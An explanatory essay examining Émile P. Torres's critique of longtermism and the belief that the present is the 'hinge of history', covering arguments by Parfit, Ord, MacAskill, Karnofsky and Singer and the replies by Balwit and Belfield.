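# Émile P. Torres's critique of longtermism and the claim that the present is uniquely pivotal

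## What does it mean to say that the present is uniquely pivotal?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. The term was proposed in 2017 by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many longtermists also believe that we are living at, or very near, the most decisive point in human history. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, became the view's best-known critic through essays in *Current Affairs*, *Aeon* and *Salon* from 2021 on. Longtermists have used similar words to make at least three different claims about the present, and whether the belief is dangerous, self-important or false depends on which claim is meant.

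### Longtermism and existential risk

Plain longtermism is modest enough that someone can accept it and still think relieving poverty today is just as urgent. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in evaluating our actions. Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, developed this version with MacAskill. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) count the far future as starting about a hundred years after a decision. They make two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses. The first is that any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that such an option does far more good in the far future than before it.

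Their argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On the most cautious of their three estimates, a hundred trillion (10^14) people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^14 × 10^-8, or a million lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 future beings, the same reduction is worth 10^16 lives. In this calculation, people who never come to exist count as a loss, which not every moral theory accepts.

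Extinction is the plainest case of what longtermists want to prevent, but not the only one. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A totalitarian regime that could stay in power forever would therefore count, even if billions of people were still alive. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but that humanity could eventually recover, so it would not meet the definition.

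### Parfit's hinge of history

The best-known phrase for the belief that the present is uniquely pivotal comes from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), the Oxford moral philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made the ethics of future generations a serious academic subject. "We live during the hinge of history," Parfit wrote near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If people acted wisely over "the next few centuries", he argued, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

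Within five sentences Parfit claims that the period is dangerous, that it is decisive, and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy. These claims may well be true together, but each could be true without the others. The period he has in mind is also long. The passage doesn't treat the people alive in 2011 as more pivotal than their great-great-grandchildren, and in 1984 he had likewise written that "the next few centuries" would be the most important in human history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit asserted the claim in print without arguing for it. Parfit did give one argument in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He argued that a single accident, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, could destroy a civilisation confined to one planet, so the critical time would end once people had settled elsewhere.

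### An unusually dangerous time

Toby Ord, also a moral philosopher at Oxford, is the best-known defender of the claim about danger. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He explained his reasoning in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk that previewed the book. He concludes from the fossil record that all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, come to no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. He judges the risk from existing human-made dangers to be about 30 times larger, or 0.3 percent, and the risk from emerging technologies to be about 50 times larger again, or 15 percent.

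Only the estimate of natural risk is based on a long record. The 15 percent is Ord's judgement, mostly about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and he told his audience that he did not expect every reader to reach the same numbers. In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, he reassessed the main risks and found the risk from climate change lower and the risk from nuclear weapons higher.

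The claim that the danger is *unusually* high compares this century with later ones as well as earlier ones. Longtermists who make this comparison often describe a "time of perils," in which existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, trace the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan and note that philosophers dispute whether we live in such a time.

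The expected fall in risk matters as much as its present height. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries, and catastrophe would come after six on average. At one in a million per century, Ord calculates that humanity could expect to last roughly a million centuries. He infers that the precipice must be brief, since people will either bring the risk down or destroy themselves. That seems right if his estimate is roughly right, but it doesn't show how likely people are to bring the risk down. Longtermists need a fair chance of that because, as MacAskill points out, if risk stays high indefinitely, humanity can't expect a very long future, and there is no longer the same reason to think that preventing extinction now is enormously valuable.

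### An unusually influential time

A time can be extremely dangerous without being influential, because the people living in it may have no power over the outcome. Suppose that in 1600 a ten-kilometre asteroid had been on course to hit the Earth within a few years. The people of that time would have been in greater danger than any generation before them, but they could not have predicted the impact, let alone deflected the asteroid.

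MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. On this definition, the claim that we live at the hinge of history means that we are among the most influential people who will ever live (among the top million, say) in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars.

Influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and had the chance to steer him away from politics, was highly influential even if they didn't take it. Influence also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the species but no way of finding that out. He is willing to call that moment "pivotal", but it was not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could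 not have turned any resources into expected good.

MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether people who want to do as much good as possible should spend their money now or invest it for somebody to spend later. At a real return of 5 percent, a sum invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the sum also grows sevenfold as a share of that economy. For a civilisation that may last billions of years, waiting two centuries uses up almost none of its future. Later donors may also choose better. In MacAskill's example, a donor with a 60 percent chance of making the right decision should pass the money to one with an 80 percent chance, even at some loss. Spending now is the better choice only if opportunities today are far better than those to come.

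MacAskill is therefore testing a bolder claim than Parfit's. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, but MacAskill asks about people alive now, because a donor deciding today has a case for saving whether the most influential time is one century away or ten. A reader could agree with Parfit and still reject the claim about today, which MacAskill himself thinks is quite unlikely to be true. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill is discussing a different question, because Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt, while MacAskill's definition assumes that humanity survives.

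Great influence is also possible without much risk of extinction. MacAskill describes a "value lock-in" view, on which some technology will let whoever is alive at the time permanently impose their values on civilisation. He associates this view chiefly with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, both of whom think the technology will be greater-than-human artificial intelligence. On their account, a machine able to improve its own intelligence might become more intelligent than all of humanity within days or weeks, and its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within reach. If people aligned those goals with human values, nobody would have to die, but the event would still determine the course of the rest of history. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the prospect "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge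 humanity has ever faced".

### The century that might settle the galaxy

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He began his "most important century" series of posts in July 2021. The first post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky 2021), argues that before 2100 people could develop the technology to expand rapidly through an apparently empty galaxy, and that this century could therefore determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years.

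Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more resources meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more resources. This feedback loop ended a couple of hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger populations. AI systems able to do scientific and technological research on their own would restore the loop, because extra resources would pay for more AI and hence for more ideas. Growth could then explode, and the result might be a civilisation able to send out spacecraft whose robots mine other planets and build settlements on them. Whoever ran the expansion might also be able to lock in the settlements' values for billions of years. In 2021, Karnofsky thought it more likely than not that this kind of AI would arrive this century.

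His thesis is more qualified than its title suggests. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that there is "a really good chance" that this is the most important century, or at least one very high on the list. He lists many reasons why humanity might never spread through the galaxy, including physical obstacles, lack of interest, self-destruction and aliens, and puts their combined probability at more than 50 percent. He also doubts that anyone can say with confidence whether filling the galaxy would be good.

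Karnofsky's best-known argument supports the importance of our era much better than the importance of our century. He writes that even if expansion through the galaxy came in 500 or 100,000 years, the delay would take up less than one pixel on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and people today would still be among the first of a staggering number. But 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, and nothing on the timeline distinguishes this one. Karnofsky concedes that our generation has less reason for urgency if expansion comes later. His case for the twenty-first century in particular therefore depends on the forecast about AI.

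Even if the forecast is right, people may not be able to steer what happens. In his summary of *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky says that by "most important" he means more than a century of great events. He also means that people now have the chance to affect huge numbers of later people, if they can understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions. He calls that a big "if", because many possible actions could make matters better or worse and it is hard to tell which. The settlement of the galaxy could begin in a century whose inhabitants are no more able to influence the future than MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

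### What a longtermist need not believe

Longtermism entails none of these claims. Something can be a priority "of our time", the phrase used in longtermism's definition, simply because people now neglect it. Greaves and MacAskill rely on neglect in this way, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

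The case for longtermism relies heavily in practice on the claim about danger. According to Greaves and Tarsney, the standard case is that new technologies have pushed existential risk to worrying levels and that society can do something about it. This requires the risk to be high and reducible today, but not that it be the highest there will ever be, or that people now have more influence than anyone to come. Concern about existential risk does not depend on longtermism either. Ord thinks that even someone unmoved by the far future would have reason to attend to it, for the sake of people alive today or out of duty to the generations who built what we have inherited.

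Someone who cares most about the far future can also conclude that a later century matters more than this one, and save for it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a longtermist sovereign wealth fund, which would pay out whenever an action would benefit the far future enough, whether within current citizens' lifetimes or long afterwards. Greaves and Tarsney discuss the private version, patient philanthropy, in which donors invest for decades or centuries and leave the spending to their successors. A government might seize the money, the successors might use it badly, or the need might be smaller by then. Greaves and Tarsney still think it very plausible that more saving of this kind would be an improvement, given how little of it anyone does now. MacAskill, who defends strong longtermism and doubts that we live at the hinge of history, concludes that altruists in general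 should mostly be investing.

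## What did Torres write about the present moment?

As a longtermist, Torres argued that humanity is in unprecedented danger, and they continued to argue this after turning against longtermism. In the two essays that made them known as a critic, published in *Current Affairs* in July 2021 and in *Aeon* on 19 October 2021, Torres does not dismiss the hinge of history as a self-aggrandizing idea, though people often summarise the later essays that way. Neither "hinge of history" nor "most important century" appears in either essay. Torres does call longtermism dangerous, religious and flattering to the rich, but these are complaints about a moral theory and the people it attracts, and they would apply equally if the decisive century were a thousand years away.

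### The longtermist years

In the 2017 book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, published under the name Phil Torres, Torres argued that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among our highest moral priorities. According to a review in the journal *Futures*, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, Torres held that there may never have been a more dangerous time than today.

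Torres set out the reasons in a Salon essay, *Is this the best possible time to be alive?* (2017), which drew on the book. They thought the present was almost certainly the best moment in history so far, and very likely the best there would ever be, because progress might well end this century. Torres counted climate change and mass extinction among the dangers but considered new technologies worse. Designer pathogens could soon let a small group, or one misanthrope, start a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 flu. A machine more intelligent than people might destroy them as casually as builders destroy an ant colony, unless its goals matched theirs almost exactly. Many scholars ranked superintelligence as the greatest known threat to human survival, and Torres agreed.

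Torres also acknowledged that every generation has had its doomsayers, but wrote that nobody a century ago faced nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence. On an early podcast, Gilliland and Ivanova's *Existential Risks to Humanity*, Torres said that people have always claimed to live at "a unique time in history", but that there is now good evidence for it.

In the Salon essay, Torres called the present a "crucial juncture in human history" and wrote that the entire future of civilisation depends on avoiding existential risks. They thought people could overcome all of these risks by acting together. This view is close to Parfit's idea of the hinge of history, a dangerous period whose outcome depends on whether people act wisely.

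Torres disagreed with Parfit about whether settling other planets would end the danger. Torres had once been enthusiastic about space settlement, but now cited the scholar Daniel Deudney, who expected colonies to fight hugely destructive wars with redirected asteroids as weapons. Torres named Parfit among those who had recommended this escape, which might create new hazards. So even as a longtermist, Torres accepted only half of the "time of perils" idea, believing that the risk was high now but that moving into space would not lower it.

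### The change of mind

In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), Torres dates their first doubts about longtermism to 2018, when they read *Here Be Dragons* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström worried about what politicians might do if they took Bostrom's calculations about tiny reductions in existential risk literally. Torres then spent three or four months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In the interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Torres and Midlane 2025), Torres recalls leaving feeling that something was not right. A few days before Christmas 2019, after promoting longtermism for about a decade, Torres wrote on social media that its wide acceptance would end in catastrophe.

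These accounts describe a change in Torres's view of what longtermism might be used to justify, but mention no second thoughts about how dangerous the present is.

Torres first set out the critique at length in a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, which was out by 8 March 2021, when Haydn Belfield (2021) posted *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. The title quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters in history, such as the world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres warned that longtermism contained everything needed to justify a genocide, but still hoped to rehabilitate the view.

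One argument in the mini-book concerns the present. Torres called longtermism millennialist, a term for movements which hold that the world is full of suffering and death but will soon become perfect. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Torres announced the mini-book, a commenter called AlexHT objected that longtermism does not describe the world this way or say that any transformation will come soon.

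Torres replied that the target was "Bostromism", which combines total utilitarianism (the theory that the world is better the more wellbeing it contains) with transhumanism (the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biology). Torres wrote that transhumanists see the human condition as wretched and want to escape it. That may be a fair answer on suffering, but it doesn't justify the word "soon", and any comparison with the hinge of history depends on that word. AlexHT pointed out that MacAskill doubts that we live at an especially influential time, but conceded that some longtermists expect a transformation within about 50 years and that similar criticisms could be made of them. The label fits those longtermists to some extent, but not those who would rather invest their money for later centuries.

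### The two essays of 2021

Torres's main example in the *Current Affairs* essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) is climate change. They quote a warning of "untold suffering" signed by more than 11,000 scientists, and argue that only immediate action by rich countries can avert it. Torres complains that longtermists, because they focus on the next billion years, see warming that kills millions as a small setback if it doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

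In this essay, Torres complains that longtermists give the present too little importance, which is nearly the opposite of accusing them of inflating its importance. The two criticisms are compatible, because someone could think that people alive now matter little in themselves but enormously for their effect on the future.

Torres also attacks the hope that superintelligence will rescue us from other risks. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given large sums to the Future of Humanity Institute, had speculated that superintelligence would become an existential risk within 10 to 50 years, and that getting it right would make the other risks much more manageable. Torres compares this to a *deus ex machina* and notes that critics call such hopes the "rapture of the nerds". "Superintelligent machines aren't going to save us," they write. The argument that AI makes this the hinge of history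 usually includes the hope Torres mocks here. They object that it is wishful and distracts rich people from climate change, which is a different objection from calling it vain.

Torres does not use the phrase "most important century" in this essay, but that proves little, since Karnofsky only began his series that month. Parfit's phrase, however, had been in print for ten years, and by October Torres could have used either one.

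Torres begins the *Aeon* essay, *Against longtermism*, by agreeing that today's danger is unprecedented. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and the linguist Noam Chomsky in support. Torres acknowledges that people have always predicted the end of the world, but says that the present fear, unlike the older ones, rests on science. Torres had already cited Hawking and drawn the contrast with earlier doomsayers in 2017, while defending longtermism. In *Aeon*, they use the same points to introduce an attack on longtermism, which they call "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

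Torres mocks longtermists as millennialists but also believes that catastrophe is near. These positions are consistent because Torres thinks the evidence supports the fear of disaster but not the hope that a friendly superintelligence will bring about a utopia. Torres can challenge longtermists who believe in a time of perils without accusing them of self-importance. Those longtermists need some grounds for expecting the danger to pass, and Torres rejects two of the grounds most often offered, space settlement and superintelligence.

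Several passages come near the charge. Torres calls longtermism a secular religion that worships "future value". In *Aeon* they describe the Future of Humanity Institute as "grandiosely named". In *Current Affairs* they write that longtermism tells wealthy people what they want to hear, that the rich may stop worrying about global poverty and are morally better for attending to more important things. Torres also reports that someone at the Future of Humanity Institute called existential risk the most important concept ever invented, and thinks this belief makes its holders intolerant of critics. Torres says three colleagues withdrew from joint projects with them under pressure from longtermists.

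In these passages, Torres accuses longtermists of vanity about their mission, their institutions and their virtue. The passage about the wealthy is the most serious, but the excuse it describes does not depend on this century being special. A billionaire who put everything into a fund for the year 3000 could feel just as superior to people who give to the poor today.

### Peter Singer's column

The two charges do appear together in "The Hinge of History", a column by the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument that the rich must aid the distant poor helped inspire effective altruism. Singer wrote it for Project Syndicate, and Common Dreams (2021) carried it on 10 October, nine days before the *Aeon* essay. If Singer drew on Torres, he must therefore have used earlier work, presumably the July essay, whose title contains both terms that Singer puts in quotation marks.

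Singer begins with an essay he wrote twelve years earlier, in which he concluded from astronomy that our place in the universe is "not particularly significant". Karnofsky's post about settling the galaxy made him reconsider. He compares it with Parfit's passage on the hinge of history, then suggests that the belief that populating the galaxy depends on us may be one more form of a "self-important delusion" that puts human beings at the centre of everything. He reasons that in a universe so large there must surely be others who would do it if we didn't.

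Singer answers the doubt himself by arguing that if intelligent life were common, we would expect to have seen some trace of it by now, and we have seen none. Following Karnofsky, he cites a 2018 paper by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and suggests that such life is most likely extremely rare, so we may be alone in the galaxy. He concludes that the idea of choices made now settling the fate of billions of stars seems wild but "could be true".

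Singer mentions Torres only after this, crediting "Phil Torres" with pointing out that longtermism can shrink every problem short of extinction to almost nothing, while providing a rationale for almost anything that improves our odds of spreading beyond Earth. He then draws comparisons to Marxism and Nazism, saying that the vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" sufficient reason for extermination. He adds that he is not suggesting that anyone who now believes in the hinge of history would condone atrocities.

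The worry about self-importance is Singer's, and he credits Torres only with the danger argument. The delusion Singer describes is also about the human species, not about philosophers or donors who overrate their own generation. A reader who remembered the column loosely could easily merge the two charges and attribute both to Torres. The common summary may have started this way, though there is no direct evidence for this.

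Torres knew Singer's column. In September 2022, in *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres 2022), they pointed out that Singer had cited their work favourably, and quoted him on the danger of shrinking present problems to almost nothing. They did not quote his phrase "self-important delusion", though they could have used these words from a famous effective altruist to accuse believers in the hinge of history of self-importance.

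### Later statements

Torres published two essays on longtermism in Salon in 2022. In the August essay, *Understanding 'longtermism'* (Torres 2022), they called longtermism a "quasi-religious worldview" and said that MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*, was meant to be a kind of Longtermist Bible. Most of the essay concerns the people around the movement. Torres still took a bleak view of the present, writing that a sixth mass extinction had begun and that environmental disasters might bring down industrial civilisation.

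In September Torres wrote about the field's marketing. They noted that the Future of Humanity Institute boasted of "several of the world's most brilliant and famous minds", and suggested that Ord had picked his one-in-six estimate partly to make the field look important to governments and donors. This charge of self-interest is awkward for Torres, who in 2017 had cited a 19 percent estimate of the chance of extinction and described the evidence behind such numbers as extremely solid.

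By 2023 Torres was more worried about what believers in an AI catastrophe might do. In the Truthdig article, they warned that people "who think we're in an apocalyptic moment with AGI" might seriously harm others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Torres wrote that Yudkowsky's extreme confidence that a misaligned AGI would kill everyone was "fueled by his egomania". Torres does trace a belief about the present to self-regard here, but only Yudkowsky's belief about the danger of AGI.

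The same year, Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, interviewed Torres for *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (Robinson 2023). Robinson spoke of "a certain arrogance", meaning the assumption that people who have found the right answers may impose them on everybody else, and Torres agreed. Torres argued that we are "absolutely clueless" about what the world will be like in a thousand or a million years, and should work on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change. This argument bears more directly on the hinge of history than anything in the 2021 essays. Influence in MacAskill's sense requires knowledge, so if Torres is right about our ignorance, people today cannot have much influence over the far future, however dangerous the times are, though Torres did not draw this conclusion.

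Since 2023 Torres has written more about "TESCREAL" than about longtermism alone. Torres coined the acronym with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they consider influential in Silicon Valley. In the 2025 interview, Torres and Midlane discussed why these ideas appeal to billionaires, and Torres repeated that longtermism is what they want to hear. Midlane wrote in his introduction that the ideologies recast tech leaders as "heroic saviours of humanity". Torres also said that they had expected to miss the sense of purpose the movement gave them, but did not miss it after leaving.

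Torres came closest to making the self-importance charge in November 2025, when the journalist Doug Henwood interviewed them for *Jacobin* (*Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres 2025). Torres said that Elon Musk "sees himself as a messianic figure" with a pivotal role in cosmic as well as human history, because his companies might be the first to build AGI and to settle Mars. *Jacobin* repeated the remark under a photograph of Musk, adding that this belief came from an ideology he shares with other tech barons.

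The phrases "hinge of history" and "most important century" don't appear in the September 2022 essay, the Truthdig article or the three interviews. Torres may have commented on the claim that the present is uniquely pivotal elsewhere, such as in the book *Human Extinction* (2023) or a 2024 paper with Gebru. The comment about Musk doesn't show Torres's view of that claim, because it concerns Musk's opinion of his own role in events, and someone could think he overrates himself while agreeing that this century will decide the fate of the galaxy.

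## Why does Torres think the belief is dangerous, and do the replies succeed?

Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous because it implies that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can have more expected value than anything done for people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives, a cut of a millionth of one percentage point has the same expected value as saving a million lives. In *Current Affairs*, Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would make it very slightly more likely that the 10^14 future people will exist. Torres writes that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, since the two options have the same expected value.

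With larger future populations, the comparison favours future people outright. Torres offers a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of the 10^23 people who, by Bostrom's estimate, could live in our cosmic neighbourhood. That share is ten billion people, ten times the number who would be lifted out of poverty.

Torres then concludes that a war or famine that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover counts as a minor setback, because it takes away almost none of the future's value. Torres also concludes that a leader could therefore defend causing such a disaster to make extinction a little less likely. The second conclusion needs an extra premise, that an action is right whenever it has the highest expected value. Someone can believe that extinction would be far worse than a world war and still think it wrong to start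 a war to reduce the chance of extinction.

The arithmetic does not specify when to act, so a donor who accepts it could still save the money for a later century. Belief in a pivotal present removes that option, because if the outcome is about to be settled, waiting could mean losing everything. The belief also weakens the ordinary protections against error, since gathering evidence, consulting other people and running a small trial first all take time. Torres comes close to this point when they warn that people who believe the stakes are so high "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone in their way.

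### The president and the lunatic

Torres's most vivid example comes from Häggström's *Here Be Dragons*. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. Häggström writes that a president who has taken Bostrom's argument to heart may decide to launch a full-scale nuclear attack and kill everyone in Germany.

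On a cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives, slightly more than the population of Germany. On larger estimates, the German deaths would be tiny compared with the benefit. But this calculation leaves out the risk that the attack itself could lead to extinction. If it raised that risk by even one in a million, for example by starting a wider nuclear war, it would cancel the whole benefit, however many future people there might be. A president who did the calculation properly would therefore almost certainly not bomb Germany, but it is troubling that the reason would have very little to do with the 80 million people who live there.

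Häggström supports longtermism and meant the story as a warning. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on the *Current Affairs* essay, he wrote that Torres had more than once cited him in a way that gave the "misleading impression" that he opposed longtermism. He had complained to Torres in 2020, without success. The complaint is fair, since the essay doesn't mention his support. Torres did mention it in *Aeon* three months later, calling it perplexing. But the example is just as disturbing coming from a longtermist, and it is harder to dismiss as hostility.

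### Do the restraints belong to the theory?

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied to both of Torres's essays in 2021. She argued that longtermists had raised this problem themselves. Several of their papers treat fanaticism as a serious worry, Bostrom was among the first to warn against simply following expected value, and the movement's organisations publish advice against doing harm for good ends. She also wrote that longtermists take moral uncertainty seriously, which steers them away from extreme acts that only one moral theory would approve of. Belfield, answering the earlier mini-book, called the Germany case a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. He found it an odd objection to raise against people who care so much about peace and disarmament.

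Torres acknowledged that some longtermists want limits on what people may do for the far future, but wrote that others do not. Bostrom, for example, had argued for keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. Belfield rejects the surveillance. He thinks the main threats come from states and large companies, so watching every individual would add too little safety to be justified. This is a good argument against the policy today, but it would fail if individuals could one day build weapons as deadly as those of states.

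The same is true of any restraint that rests on consequences. Longtermism implies that people shouldn't start nuclear wars, but only as long as those wars make extinction more likely. A rule against killing innocent people has to come from outside longtermism. Longtermists are entitled to add one, because longtermism is a view about what to prioritize, not a complete moral theory. Similarly, someone who thinks malaria is the world's most urgent problem needs a separate reason not to steal money for bed nets.

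Still, longtermism makes such a rule unusually hard to maintain. Many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but would allow it to save a million. A rule with that exception gives little protection against a calculation in which trillions of lives are at stake. To stop Häggström's president reliably, longtermists need either an absolute prohibition or a principled reason to discount tiny probabilities. Appealing to moral uncertainty may not help much, because if people weigh each theory by how likely it is to be true and how much would be at stake if it were, the theory with the highest stakes will tend to determine their decision.

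Belfield also argues that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. If Ord is right that the risk this century is one in six, and policies such as arms control could cut it by 1 to 10 percent, then the chance of success is far from tiny. Balwit adds that some people think the danger in the next few decades is high enough to justify the work for the sake of people already alive.

These replies make the case for reducing risk much more reasonable, but they depend on the belief that the present is unusually dangerous, and that belief also raises the stakes of each decision. If 10^14 lives are to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a trillion lives. A leader who thought one drastic act could achieve that would feel a far stronger pull towards it than the president in the story. So the replies answer the charge of fanaticism, in the technical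 sense, better than they answer the charge of danger. Torres's two 2021 essays establish a risk in how people might use the theory, but neither reports any violence that longtermism has inspired.

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprints about half of Balwit's reply and answers it passage by passage. One of Torres's examples challenges the view that only the total amount of wellbeing matters, which is a more basic issue than restraints. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million happy people from being born in a thousand years. On that view, the two do equal harm, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy. Torres finds this absurd because Suzy has no victims.

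Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth is sterile. Would-be parents would suffer, but she thinks it would also be sad that nobody was left to enjoy music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies this further loss and calls people who never exist "figments of our imagination". If Torres is right, nearly all the lives in Greaves and MacAskill's sum drop out of it. Some longtermist concerns would survive, such as the fear of a permanent dictatorship, whose victims would be real. Balwit answers that every known theory about the value of future populations has implications that most people find hard to accept. Torres acknowledges the problems with their own side's theories but doesn't try to solve them here.

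### Did Torres quote fairly?

Balwit accuses Torres of cutting quotations to make longtermists look callous. Torres replies that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she worked at the institute Bostrom ran. That is a reason to check her examples, but Torres does not dispute the omissions in the two that follow.

Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out how his sentence begins, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from one moral theory. Torres answers that their target is the view Bostrom sets out, whether or not he holds it, and that they argue elsewhere in the essay that utilitarianism is central to that view. This is a reasonable way to criticise a theory, but it doesn't justify omitting the words that would have told readers whose priority it was. Torres has better evidence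 in another passage, where Bostrom warns against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, also thought this harsh.

The other quotation is Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres omits, Bostrom writes of this kind of collapse and an existential catastrophe that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replies that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays almost no role in Bostrom's thought, while "existential risk" plays a large one. Torres seems right about Bostrom's priorities, since Bostrom never suggests dividing effort equally between the two. But Torres used the quotation to show how little a massacre matters to longtermists, and the omitted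 sentence is the part of the passage most relevant to that claim.

Belfield conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that Ord's version of longtermism avoids them. Bostrom counted failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe in itself. Ord instead speaks of the destruction of humanity's potential and proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would work out what they value before doing anything irreversible. If they then decided never to leave Earth or alter human nature, longtermists could accept this as a legitimate choice. Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across.

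Each side has accused the other of attacking a position nobody holds. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username philosophytorres, Torres sarcastically commended a critic's "take-down of various straw men". In a 2022 interview with the American broadcaster NPR that mentioned Torres's critiques, MacAskill described criticism of this kind as "attacking a straw man". Torres replied that Greaves and MacAskill's own paper estimates that the Milky Way could hold 10^45 digital people, although MacAskill's book for general readers says almost nothing about them. MacAskill had told a questioner on Reddit that he ran out of space. Torres guesses that MacAskill feared the idea would sound too strange.

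Torres has firmer evidence in a 2019 forum post by MacAskill about how to define longtermism. MacAskill called a stronger definition, that long-run outcomes should concern us most, "probably right", but he preferred a weaker one, partly because it would appeal to more of the public and more policymakers. So Torres did not invent the strong view, which MacAskill has also defended in print. The straw man charge is fairer where Torres presents a universe full of simulated minds as what longtermists in general want. The case for longtermism doesn't depend on such minds. Belfield points out that even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species, trillions of people would still be born.

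### Climate change

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Torres treats this ranking as proof of misplaced priorities. Balwit answers that Torres confuses declining to call climate change an existential risk with not caring about it. Torres denies ever saying that longtermists don't care, but the *Current Affairs* essay comes very close to saying so. It attributes to longtermists the view that "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions die in a climate catastrophe, as long as enough of civilisation survives.

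Ord's numbers don't support that conclusion. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10^14 future lives is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. By longtermist arithmetic, climate change is an enormous problem, though it ranks below a larger one.

Most longtermists who work on risks other than climate change are asking where an extra dollar or career would do the most good. Balwit wrote in 2021 that work on climate change received $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and companies, while all longtermist causes together received about $200 million. An extra million dollars could plausibly achieve more where so few people were working. Longtermists can accept this and still want governments to spend much more on the climate, as Balwit believed almost all of them did.

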